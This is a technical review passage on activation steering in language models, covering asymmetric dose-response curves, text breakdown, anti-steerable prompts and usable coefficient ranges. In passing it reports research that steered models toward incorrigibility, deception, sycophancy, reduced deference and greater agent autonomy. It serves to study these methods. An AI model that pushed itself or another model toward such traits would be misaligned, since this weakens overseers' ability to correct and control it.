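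In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models in both directions along eight thinking styles from Carl Jung's psychology, which they used only as labels. The steered models then filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Unsteered scores were between 64 and 90 out of 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest score a vector could produce was on average 26 points below the unsteered score, and the highest was only 6 points above it. No score on any model rose by more than 10.8 points.

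The steering strength was increased in each direction until fewer than 80% of runs gave a readable answer sheet. In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and style, the lowest score came at a greater strength, ignoring sign, than the highest score. For one style on Llama, the lowest score came at −0.30 times the activation's length and the highest at +0.05 times. This pattern would appear if scores stopped rising early or if answer sheets became unreadable early.

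A bounded rating or questionnaire score can level off simply because it reaches the end of its scale. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found a ceiling in an unbounded measure, the average logit difference between the two answers to a question. To choose a strength for each steering vector, they measured this difference at regular intervals of α from −2 to 2 and took the largest α in the region where it was still rising. They report that performance degrades beyond ±2.

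Anderson and colleagues tested steering on six behaviors, including corrigibility, in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Steering moved the models much further toward incorrigibility than toward corrigibility, so the researchers reversed the dataset and steered toward incorrigibility in all their experiments. They attribute the difference to the models already being highly corrigible without steering, especially the two 7B models.

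That explanation is incomplete, because under the log-odds law a high baseline changes the starting point and leaves the slope alone. Something inside the model must also respond less on the corrigible side, and normalization could be the cause. If the activation already has a cosine s with the steering vector, adding a vector k times as long as the activation gives:

new cosine = (s + k) / √(1 + 2sk + k²)

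Suppose s = 0.6. Adding half the activation's length raises the cosine to 0.81, and subtracting the same amount lowers it to 0.12, a change more than twice as large. The activation already points partly along the vector, so it has less room to turn toward the vector than away from it. Measuring the cosines of the unsteered activations would test this explanation. In a log-odds plot, this kind of ceiling makes the curve flatten on the side the model already favors and stay steep on the other. The corrigibility vector in the previous table showed little imbalance in log-odds, but Llama 2 7B started at only 64%.

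The rule for choosing α is based only on where the rising region ends on the positive side, so the chosen strength may not suit subtraction. The rule also uses forced-choice results, which can keep improving after free text has deteriorated.

### When subtraction does not produce the opposite

Subtracting a "joy" vector makes joyful text less likely, but whether it makes text sad depends on which examples were subtracted to build the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish contrastive vectors, which are built by subtracting the mean activation on texts about the opposite concept, from vectors built by subtracting the mean activation on arbitrary texts.

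In their simplified model, steering multiplies each token's weight by exp(αM), where M depends on the texts used to build the vector. Suppose there are eleven concepts, all equally likely before steering, and any word is ten times as likely after a prompt about its own concept as after other prompts. A vector that contrasts joyful texts with sad ones gives M = log 10 ≈ 2.3 for joyful words, −2.3 for sad words and 0 for all others. If the contrasting texts are instead spread evenly over the ten other concepts, joyful words still have M ≈ 2.3, but the words of each other concept have M ≈ −0.23.

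| | Joy at α = 1 | Sadness at α = 1 | Joy at α = −1 | Sadness at α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector built against sad text | 52% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Vector built against arbitrary text | 56% | 4% | 0.8% | 10% |

Sadness starts with a probability of 9%. Subtracting the contrastive vector makes it the most likely concept, while subtracting the other vector removes joy and leaves the remaining concepts in their original proportions. A joy score would be near zero in both cases, so a researcher needs a separate score for the opposite trait to distinguish the two effects.

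At very large strengths, adding and subtracting a vector v lead to two different fixed distributions of tokens. In models such as Llama, normalization only rescales the vector, so reversing v reverses the sign of every limiting logit. The probability of each token under −v is therefore proportional to 1 divided by its probability under v. Suppose the limiting distribution for a joy vector gives "happy" a probability of 90%, "table" 9.89%, "sad" 0.1% and "ledger" 0.01%. Reversing the vector then gives "ledger" about 91% and "sad" about 9%. The most likely token under −v is the one that v suppresses most, which need not be an antonym.

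Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined the most likely tokens at α = −200 for six concepts, including joy, evil and lying, and found none related to the corresponding concept. Their theory predicts that subtracting the vector only lowers the probability of the target concept's words, whereas the probability of most of these words peaks at a positive α.

The personality vectors of Feng and colleagues show a milder version of the problem. The vectors for opposite traits point in strongly opposed directions, yet subtracting one does not have the same effect as adding the other. Subtracting "dependable" still leaves a dependability rating of 69, while adding "careless" at the same coefficient raises the carelessness rating from 3 to 84. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the ratings use different instructions and the vectors may differ in length. Even so, adding "careless" is a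 better way to produce careless text than subtracting "dependable".

### Unequal damage to the text

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi et al., 2025) introduced an automated way to build vectors for character traits. The method instructs a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and takes the difference between the mean activations. Its experiments mainly subtracted the vectors to suppress unwanted traits. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) both added and subtracted vectors built with this method, for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and helplessness. GPT-4.1-mini rated 200 answers per trait from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait and for coherence.

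Izawa and colleagues found that steering reduced coherence in both directions, but amplifying a trait reduced it at smaller coefficients and more steeply than suppressing it. This held for all six traits on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They reason that an extreme persona is far from the text these models usually write, while suppression moves them back toward ordinary answers. If so, which direction reduces coherence sooner depends on the trait and on the model's starting behavior. The readability vector of Braun and colleagues fits this idea, since neither simple nor complicated prose is unusual, and it reduced the fluency of summaries about equally at α = −1.5 and α = 1.5.

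Part of the gap may come from the coherence score, which measures clarity and the absence of hallucinations and confusion. Successfully steering a model toward hallucination therefore lowers its coherence by definition. Humor and passion should be less affected, but they showed the same pattern.

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent, so a researcher who relied on this standard capability test would conclude that steering does no harm in either direction. Izawa and colleagues also measured perplexity by having the unsteered model score the steered text. It rose about equally in both directions on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it rose much more when they amplified the trait than when they suppressed it.

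The decay factor D(α) of Xu and colleagues can describe unequal damage through α₀, the coefficient at which the steered activation is closest to normal activations. If α₀ is not zero, steering with one sign first moves the activation back toward the normal region. For example, with α₀ = 0.5, L = 4 and r = 1, D is 0.64 at α = 2 and 0.39 at α = −2. Quality plotted against α would then peak to one side of zero.

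Damage to the model can also make suppression look easier than it is. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) describes five steering directions built from training gradients, which are used to update a model's weights. All five suppressed their target behavior to near zero, but only two, for bullet points and code, amplified it substantially. The paper attributes this to suppression needing to disrupt only one pathway, while amplification has to compete with many alternatives. If so, a poorly aimed intervention could also suppress a behavior by disrupting it. Comparing each direction with a random one of the same length would show how much of the suppression is specific to that direction.

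### A wide sweep in both directions

Mráz and Shenk ran such controls. They also tested their time-preference vector on a task it was not built for, a choice between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. Delays ranged from one hour to ten years, and the later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one. For each condition they estimated an indifference multiplier, which is how many times larger the later sum must be before the model chooses it.

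The multiplier is bounded because its logarithm is log 100 times the share of questions on which the model takes the money now, with wider gaps between tested ratios counting for more. Dividing the logarithm by log 100 recovers this weighted share. The table shows the share converted to log-odds for the runs with sampled answers.

| Layer | Multiplier at −128 | 0 | +128 | Log-odds of "now" at −128 | Log-odds of "now" at +128 |
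|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | +0.93 | −1.05 |
| 28 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | +1.16 | −1.34 |
| 32 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | +1.45 | −2.78 |
| 36 | 12.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | +1.24 | −2.60 |
| 40 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | +0.87 | −2.21 |
| 44 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | +1.08 | −0.40 |
| 48 | 15.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 | +1.44 | −0.58 |

The last two columns are changes from the unsteered model. Judging by the raw multiplier, subtraction seems to have the larger effect at every layer. In log-odds, the two directions are nearly balanced at layers 24 and 28, addition is about twice as strong at layers 32 to 40, and subtraction is about 2.5 times as strong at layers 44 and 48. The log-odds at layers 32 to 40 are imprecise because the model almost always waits at +128, and small changes in a share near zero change the log-odds a lot. The imbalance at layers 44 and 48 doesn't have this problem, so it is the better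 evidence that a real asymmetry remains, although a different layer would have given the opposite result.

The controls used random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the time-preference vector. They moved choices by at most 5.6 points on the questions about short- and long-term options. On the money task, the multiplier at −128 was 4.6 to 14.5 times the multiplier at +128 with the real vector, depending on the layer. With the random vectors, it was 0.39 to 1.69 times. The real vector's effect is clearly specific to its direction. But at a ratio of 0.39, switching a random vector from +128 to −128 changed the multiplier by a factor of 2.6, more than the 1.4-fold change from adding the real vector at layer 44. Some of the imbalance at individual layers may therefore come from the size of the disturbance.

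Mráz and Shenk also tested how steering affects capability, using TravelPlanner, a benchmark on which a model writes itineraries that must satisfy many constraints. They steered layer 40 and counted how many common-sense checks the plans passed. Subtracting the vector lowered the pass rate. Adding a moderate amount raised it, and adding it at strength 128 lowered it again, probably because the text became less coherent. Subtracting the vector may also have made the text less coherent, or it may have made the model favor the short term and so plan worse without writing worse. Rating the coherence of the itineraries separately would show which.

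## When more steering produces less of the behavior, or its opposite

More steering can produce less of a behavior for three different reasons. The text may be breaking down, so a judge no longer finds the behavior in it. The behavior may weaken or turn into its opposite while the text stays readable. Or the vector may raise the behavior on average and lower it on particular prompts, known as anti-steerable examples. The distinction matters in practice. Lowering the coefficient α fixes a breakdown, and flipping the sign of the vector can fix a consistent reversal, but neither helps when the same vector pushes different prompts in different directions. (The "bump" that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, where a single token's probability peaks and falls, is not a reversal, because the concept as a whole can keep gaining probability.)

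### Scores that fall because the text breaks down

One sign of breakdown is that two measures of the same behavior disagree. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at strength α = 8 almost always shifted the logit difference between the two answers to a forced-choice question. But the model's free-form text was often incoherent or off topic, and its sentiment score fell as α grew. Someone who looked only at the sentiment score would conclude that the vector had stopped working or reversed.

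Accuracy on factual tasks can fall for the same reason. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares the accuracy and coherence of steered answers from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Answers rated near 1 for coherence were right 30–35% of the time, and answers rated 5 were right 70–90% of the time. Across individual answers, the correlation was only about 0.30 on both models, so coherence accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in accuracy. Incoherence is therefore a strong sign that an answer is wrong, but many wrong answers are coherent.

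### A sweep over agent behaviors

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, reports dose-response curves that seem to change direction while the model still works. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The vectors targeted five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (openness to new or uncertain approaches) and deference to the user.

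To build the vectors, Yap trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Yap then trained a linear probe to predict each trait from these features and converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the model's activations.

The model worked through 50 scenarios of up to five turns each at 36 settings, including no steering, for a total of 1,800 runs. It could run code, search the web, read files, write files or ask the user. Yap measured behavior by counting tool calls, not by rating the text. Without steering, 78% of the calls were questions to the user, and the model called no tools in 38% of scenarios. The table gives averages per scenario with the vector added at every token.

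| Vector | α | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |
| Deference | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| | 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
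| | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Yap describes the autonomy curve as a smooth inverted U, but the points fit a rise, a plateau between α = 2 and 3, and a drop to zero just as well. Yap places the collapse above α = 5, but the curve has already reached zero at 5. Yap tested no strengths between 3 and 5, so the data don't show where the collapse begins. The decline is almost certainly a breakdown, since the model stops using all of its tools at the same tested strength.

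One of Yap's measures can't detect this breakdown. It counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that writes gibberish scores perfectly. At α = 2, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors raised this score by 1.29 standard deviations, more than the autonomy vector did (0.94). Yet Yap concluded that both vectors only suppress behavior, meaning the model stops asking the user and does little else instead. The persistence vector was supposed to increase the number of turns but cut it by 0.52 standard deviations. That could be a reversal, but a model that has become inactive would also take fewer turns.

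The tool-use vector is Yap's main example of a curve that changes direction. At α = 2, the model called no tool in 58% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering, so the vector seemed to make it less eager to use tools. At α = 3, that share fell to 26%, and the model made 4.26 calls per scenario, compared with 1.34 without steering. Web searches made up 88% of those calls. Yap calls this a phase transition, in which the model passes through unstable formatting and settles into a new mode of behavior.

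The evidence for a change of direction is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The average number of calls per scenario rises throughout, from 1.34 at α = 0 to 1.50, 1.82 and 4.26 at α = 1, 2 and 3. Among scenarios with at least one call, the average also rises steadily, from 2.2 to 3.1, 4.3 and 5.8. Only the share of scenarios with any tool call dips, with 29 of 50 scenarios silent instead of 19. That difference is about two standard errors, too small to meet the strict significance threshold Yap set for the study. If the formatting was unstable, some silent scenarios may also contain attempted calls that the software failed to read.

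The new mode at α = 3 may be partly a breakdown too. Yap reports that calls other than questions increased by 0.63 standard deviations at α = 2 but only 0.39 at α = 3, even though the average is far higher at α = 3. This is possible only if the counts at α = 3 vary enormously, with a standard deviation of about 13 around a mean of 4, so at least one scenario must have contained dozens of calls. That looks more like a loop than eagerness. Yap's only coherence check was whether the model called any tool, which would not catch a loop.

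The deference vector made the model less deferential by the study's own measure. At α = 2, the model asked the user 0.38 questions per scenario, down from 1.04, and did more on its own. The measure may be at fault. Yap defined deference as following instructions literally, not challenging the user and holding back suggestions, and a model that follows instructions literally may have less reason to ask questions. Yap did not test negative coefficients, which would have shown whether the reversed vector makes the model ask more questions.

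These results come from a single author who tested one model at whole-number coefficients, without a difference-of-means vector for comparison. They show that a curve's shape can depend heavily on what the researcher counts, but do not establish that tool use itself reverses.

### Vectors that push the wrong way at every strength

Yap's tool-use and risk-calibration vectors came from the same layer and the same autoencoder. Their probes were almost equally accurate (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), but only the tool-use vector redirected behavior, so a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch, in which a vector that detects a concept well suppresses it when added.

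They studied attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each head and each of five concepts, they built a difference-of-means vector. An inverted vector has to satisfy three conditions. It must separate texts with the concept from texts without it. The concept must respond strongly in the wrong direction. And the response must run steadily that way over a range of α in which the output has not degraded. With f(α) for the average concept score, they measure the strength of the inversion as:

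inversion = max f(α) over α ≤ 0 − min f(α) over α ≥ 0

If the score is 0.7 at the most negative coefficient, 0.5 without steering and 0.3 at the most positive coefficient, the inversion is 0.4. A curve that peaks at zero also has a positive inversion. For example, a score of 0.5 without steering and 0.3 at both ends gives an inversion of 0.2, even though steering in either direction lowers the score. To exclude such curves, Torop and colleagues require a steady response, meaning a strong negative rank correlation between α and the score.

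Adding the vector always makes the steered head's output look more like the concept. Torop and colleagues found that ordinary and inverted vectors differ in their effect on later heads that also detect the concept. An ordinary vector moves those heads' outputs toward the concept, while an inverted vector moves them away from it, as if the concept were absent. Torop and colleagues treat this as a symptom that identifies inverted vectors and do not claim that it causes the inversion.

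A researcher can check for this symptom without generating or scoring any text, then flip the vector's sign if necessary. Torop and colleagues added this check to inference-time intervention, an established method that steers the attention heads best at detecting a concept. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. This is much better evidence for a true reversal than the agent sweep, because the definition rules out degraded text and flipping the sign improved most results. However, the evidence concerns individual attention heads, while most of the curves in earlier sections come from steering the whole residual stream.

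### Answers that recover partway through

A steered model can also show less of the concept while still writing coherently, because it abandons the concept in the middle of an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while being steered toward human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering was still on.

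Claude 4.5 Haiku split each answer into attempts wherever the answering model explicitly started over, and rated each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths around a threshold, the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Successful recoveries peaked slightly below it. Weaker steering rarely pulled the answer off topic, and stronger steering caused repetition that left little chance of recovering. An unsteered model that had to continue an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, so much of the effect seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text.

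Answers that go off topic and then recover are too rare in practice to put a dip in the middle of a dose-response curve, though in principle they could. At the peak, 1.0% of about 226 answers recovered, or roughly two, which is also too few to locate the peak precisely. An instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, enough to visibly lower an average. A system prompt that tells the model to stay on topic could therefore change the shape of the curve.

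### Anti-steerable examples

In 2024, Tan and colleagues fitted a separate line to each prompt's dose-response curve and called its slope the prompt's steerability. They called a prompt anti-steerable if the slope was negative, and in several datasets almost half the prompts were anti-steerable. This conflicts with the log-odds law, under which every prompt has the same slope, so none should respond backward to a vector that works on average.

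The slopes clustered around a single value for one corrigibility dataset, but for others, such as preference for quick rewards, they often formed two clusters, in some cases with one below zero. Tan and colleagues traced part of this to the answer labels. Suppose each unit of α adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the behavior and 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer is labeled "B". The slope is then 1.5 on questions where "B" shows the behavior and −0.5 where "A" does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average slope is 0.5, but half the prompts are anti-steerable.

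Balanced labels did not prevent this. The labels explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

Braun used a simpler criterion, counting a prompt as anti-steerable if its logit difference is lower at α = 1 than without steering. The vectors came from 250 pairs per dataset and were tested on 500 prompts. About a third of prompts were anti-steerable overall, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that responded best to steering, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the format of the examples used to build the vector. In the six that responded worst, it was around half.

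The two ways of counting can disagree about the same prompt. Suppose the logit difference rises in a straight line from −3 at α = −1.5 to 0 at α = 0, then is 0.5 at α = 0.5, −0.2 at α = 1 and −1 at α = 1.5. The fitted slope is about +0.8, so Tan and colleagues would call the prompt steerable. By Braun's rule it is anti-steerable, because the value at α = 1 is below 0. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* uses "anti-steerable" differently, for the roughly one in four prompts that barely respond at ordinary strengths.

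A share of 50% doesn't mean that the vector works backward on half the prompts in any consistent way. Braun's rule counts every decrease, however small. If the effects on individual prompts follow a bell curve, the anti-steerable share is:

share = Φ(−mean effect / standard deviation of the effects)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predicted share of anti-steerable examples is 50% for a vector with no average effect, one third for a mean effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and 3% for 1.9 standard deviations. Many anti-steerable examples may therefore be the lower tail of a weak and noisy effect. The two-cluster datasets are better evidence that some prompts really respond in the opposite way.

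### What predicts them

The two properties that Braun linked to successful steering, agreement between the example pairs and separation of the two groups of activations, also predict the share of anti-steerable examples. Braun measures agreement as the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's activation difference. For separation, Braun projects all the activations onto the steering direction and calculates:

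d′ = |mean with trait − mean without| / √(average of the two variances)

Higher values of either went with fewer anti-steerable examples. Braun also divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the steering vector, which is their average. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and rises as their directions vary, because they then partly cancel in the average. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. The inverse of the ratio is the average cosine between the differences and the vector, weighted by length, so typical pairs had a cosine of about 0.5 with the vector in the most steerable datasets and under 0.25 in the least steerable.

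The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in every dataset, so Braun attributes the problem to the differences pointing in different directions rather than to prompts needing very different doses.

Changing the format of the training examples did not eliminate anti-steerable prompts. Braun tried seven formats, some with instructions or worked examples in the prompt. The resulting vectors differed, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet every format left between 29% and 43% of prompts anti-steerable. The same datasets responded well or badly whatever the format. The vectors' effects on individual prompts agreed much less, and for some pairs of formats they were negatively correlated. A behavior may therefore have a fairly stable share of anti-steerable prompts, while the vector determines which prompts they are.

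Braun tested only one model, on forced choices. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within each group:

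SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with trait + total variance without)

The ratio's correlation with average steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 on individual models. In a simulation with a known true concept direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction. This supports the idea that steering fails when the vector doesn't align with the concept's direction.

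However, part of the correlation may come from dose. A longer vector raises the signal-to-noise ratio but also delivers more steering per unit of α, which makes the slope steeper. Braun's result for anti-steerable examples is less open to this objection, because a larger dose of the same vector does not change the direction of a nearly linear response. Bhattarai and Alhanai predict average steerability and do not report the anti-steerable share, so nobody has yet confirmed that part of Braun's finding on their wider set of models.

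### Checks that separate the three cases

A researcher can't tell which problem they have from the average score at a few coefficients. The table lists the results to expect from four further checks.

| Check | Text breaks down | Behavior reverses in coherent text | Anti-steerable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on forced choices | Often still rising when the judged score falls | Fall as well | Rise on average |
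| Coherence where the score falls | Low | Close to the unsteered level | Close to the unsteered level |
| Curves for individual prompts | Most fall at high α | Most turn the same way | Some slope down from small α |
| Flipping the vector's sign | Text still breaks down at high α | Restores the behavior if the vector is inverted throughout | Helps some prompts and harms others |

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies the first check by plotting the rate of sycophantic answers beside the average sycophancy logit across the full range of coefficients. It uses ten random vectors as a control and omits settings where the output had degraded. Because forced choices also drift toward chance at extreme strength, a fall in log-odds counts as a reversal only if the text is still coherent at that coefficient.

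Evaluations should rate coherence at every coefficient, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) does by measuring fluency and relevance to the instruction alongside the concept. Averaging only the coherent answers is a poor substitute, because the answers that stay coherent at high α may be the ones the vector affected least. Their average concept score could therefore fall even if the vector's effect never reverses.

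Counting the answers that flip in each direction reveals anti-steerable examples that a net effect hides. If steering flips 40% of answers toward the behavior and 15% away from it, the net gain is 25 percentage points, the same as for a vector that flips 25% toward it and none away. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports the two kinds of flip separately, along with flips on unrelated control questions. *Genesis Steering* (2026) instead finds the lowest dose that flips the answer to each prompt, which shows how much sensitivity varies. Finding out whether an answer flips back at a higher dose requires the full curve.

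The coefficients tested also have to be closely spaced and scaled to suit the layer. Testing Yap's tool-use vector at 1.5 and 2.5, with more scenarios, would show whether the dip at α = 2 extends to nearby coefficients or is noise. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used one fixed grid of coefficients at several layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. Activations at layer 24 were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, and the grid applied proportionally more force there, which broke the text. A grid like that can miss the whole working range and cover only the decline.

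## How wide the usable range is for different behaviors and models

The usable window runs from the smallest steering coefficient α that has a real effect on the behavior to the largest one that leaves the text good enough to use. Some vectors have a wide window, while others have none because the text becomes unusable before the behavior appears. The width depends on the behavior, the model and the layer, as well as on how large an effect the researcher counts as real and how much damage to the text they accept.

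### The two edges

The usable range starts at the smallest α whose effect exceeds noise. Some of this noise comes from random variation between text samples and shrinks as researchers generate more of them. The rest is the disturbance that almost any added vector causes, which researchers measure by adding random vectors of the same length.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, ran this control in a study of 20 behaviors, including organization, financial risk-taking and obedience. The model chose between two sensible ways of handling a situation, such as unpacking the groceries or leaving them in the bags until needed. On Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much the share of answers choosing one option changed between a fixed negative coefficient and a fixed positive one. The change averaged 77.9 percentage points with the vector built for the behavior and 9.1 points with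 random vectors.

Outperforming a random vector is a weak test, however, because an effect can be well above noise without being the intended one. Vectors built for a different behavior and almost perpendicular to the correct vector still produced a gap of 42.8 points. In one case, a vector for sensation seeking made the model leave its recipes scattered, just as the vector for organization did, but the model's stated reason was the thrill of the hunt.

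The upper edge is the largest α at which quality stays above a stated floor, and researchers set that floor very differently. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) counts a change of behavior as coherent only if fewer than 10% of texts degenerate and the cross-entropy of the steered text, as scored by the unsteered model, stays below twice its baseline. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 1% of answers that their software could not read and at most 5% that looped. They counted a text of 30 words or more as looping if fewer than a quarter of its words were distinct. Clumsy or rambling text can stay within these limits, so they exclude only gross collapse.

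Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, published enough numbers to show how much the floor matters. They built difference-of-means vectors for pairs of opposing human values, such as self-direction (independence) against security. Each steered model talked with a simulated user for ten turns. A judge model rated the coherence of every reply from 0 to 100, and the table gives the averages for conversations where the user pushed toward the same value as the vector.

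| Model | Steered toward | Unsteered | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Self-direction | 83.5 | 87.5 | 87.7 | – | 89.5 |
| | Security | 83.5 | 45.7 | 25.0 | – | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-direction | 92.9 | – | 92.4 | 91.0 | 69.4 |
| | Security | 92.9 | – | 90.3 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Self-direction | 93.1 | – | 92.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| | Security | 93.1 | – | 92.7 | 79.3 | 15.4 |

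The judge's instructions reserve scores of 85 and above for highly coherent text, and 65 to 84 for text with minor problems. Liscio and colleagues chose α = 4 for both Llama models because it was the smallest tested coefficient with a clear effect. For security, Llama-3.1-70B has a coherence of 79.3 at α = 4. That coefficient is usable if the minimum acceptable score is 65, but no coefficient is usable if the minimum is 85. For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of minimum hardly matters, because coherence drops from 90.3 at α = 3 to 28.5 at α = 4. Any usable range for that vector would lie between those two tested values.

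A fixed floor is also stricter for models with lower baselines. Qwen3-14B scores 83.5 without steering, so it would fail a floor of 85 before any steering was applied. Limiting the drop from each model's own baseline, for example to 10 points, avoids this problem.

Without steering, all three models lean toward self-direction, so the collapse under steering toward security fits Izawa and colleagues' suggestion that text breaks down sooner when steering moves a model away from its usual behavior. Results for the second pair of values, universalism (fairness and broad welfare) and power, don't fit this pattern. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B leans toward universalism, but at α = 4 its coherence was 24.5 when steered toward universalism and 84.8 when steered toward power. Qwen3-14B instead broke down when steered toward power. A model's default preference therefore doesn't reliably predict which steering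 direction has the narrower usable range.

The usable range may also narrow over a conversation. Liscio and colleagues found that steering effects often faded or reversed after a few turns, so a coefficient that is barely strong enough for a single reply may be too weak later.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when comparing methods by fixing the quality and letting α vary. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search between α = 0 and α = 10 to bring average coherence close to a target. It then interpolates the trait score at exactly that target, so all methods are compared at the same coherence. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as α grows. Coherence rose slightly over the tested range for Qwen3-14B's self-direction vector, and with a vector like that the search could run to its upper limit without reaching the target.

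### Putting windows on a common scale

A window from 1 to 3 in one study may be wider or narrower than a window from 40 to 160 in another, because the vectors differ in length. Liu and colleagues measured how misleading the raw numbers are. They scaled every vector to length 1, so that α was the length of the added vector, and looked for the one pair of coefficients that changed behavior most across all 20 behaviors while staying above their quality floor. They then divided each coefficient by the average length of the original difference-of-means vectors for the 20 behaviors.

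| Model | Layer | Length of original vector | Endpoints (raw α) | Endpoints (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1.3 | −2, +3 | −1.59, +2.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 | 2.3 | −5, +5 | −2.21, +2.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 9.7 | −20, +40 | −2.06, +4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21 | 15.3 | −40, +60 | −2.62, +3.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 43.2 | −100, +150 | −2.31, +3.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11 | 28.5 | −40, +60 | −1.40, +2.11 |
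| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 50.2 | −140, +160 | −2.79, +3.19 |

The raw positive endpoints range from 3 to 160 and so differ by a factor of about 50, but after rescaling they range from 2.11 to 4.11, a factor of less than two. A rescaled value of 2 means steering moves the activation twice as far as an actual switch from one behavior to the other does, measured along the same direction.

Liu and colleagues conclude that this narrow band comes from the models rather than their procedure, but the evidence only partly supports that. They chose the range of coefficients to test on each model, and for most models that range limited the positive endpoint to at most twice the value they found. For Qwen2.5-32B, both endpoints are the largest coefficients they tried, so its window may be wider. The endpoints also mark the largest effect within the quality limits, and the text may stay acceptable somewhat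 beyond them.

Other studies use other units. Some divide the length of the added vector by the length of the activation:

relative dose = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

The positive endpoint for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.29 on this scale, because the average activation at layer 8 has a length of 10.45. The best strength was near 0.5 when dlouapre steered a Llama model toward the Eiffel Tower. Studies of sparse autoencoders usually express α as a multiple of the highest activation recorded for the feature. Converting between these scales requires knowing the lengths of both v and h.

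The ratio of the upper edge to the lower edge needs no conversion. Near zero, steering shifts the log-odds of a behavior by aα and costs cα² in quality. If the researcher wants a shift of at least Δ and accepts a loss of at most q, the edges are:

α_low = Δ/a  and  α_high = √(q/c)

The ratio of the upper edge to the lower edge is (a/Δ)·√(q/c). If it is below 1, the window is empty. Doubling the length of the vector doubles a and quadruples c, which leaves the ratio unchanged. If the floor permits four times the loss, the upper edge doubles. A window from 1 to 3 and one from 40 to 120 both have a ratio of 3, so they give a researcher the same proportional margin for error. Both laws fail at large coefficients, so the formula is only a rough guide.

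### Differences between behaviors

Bas and Novak ran the broadest comparison of behavior types. They divided 50 behaviors into five groups: personality traits, misalignment behaviors such as deception, persona archetypes such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting cues such as double spacing. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested coefficients (α) from 1 to 20. As α grew, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout.

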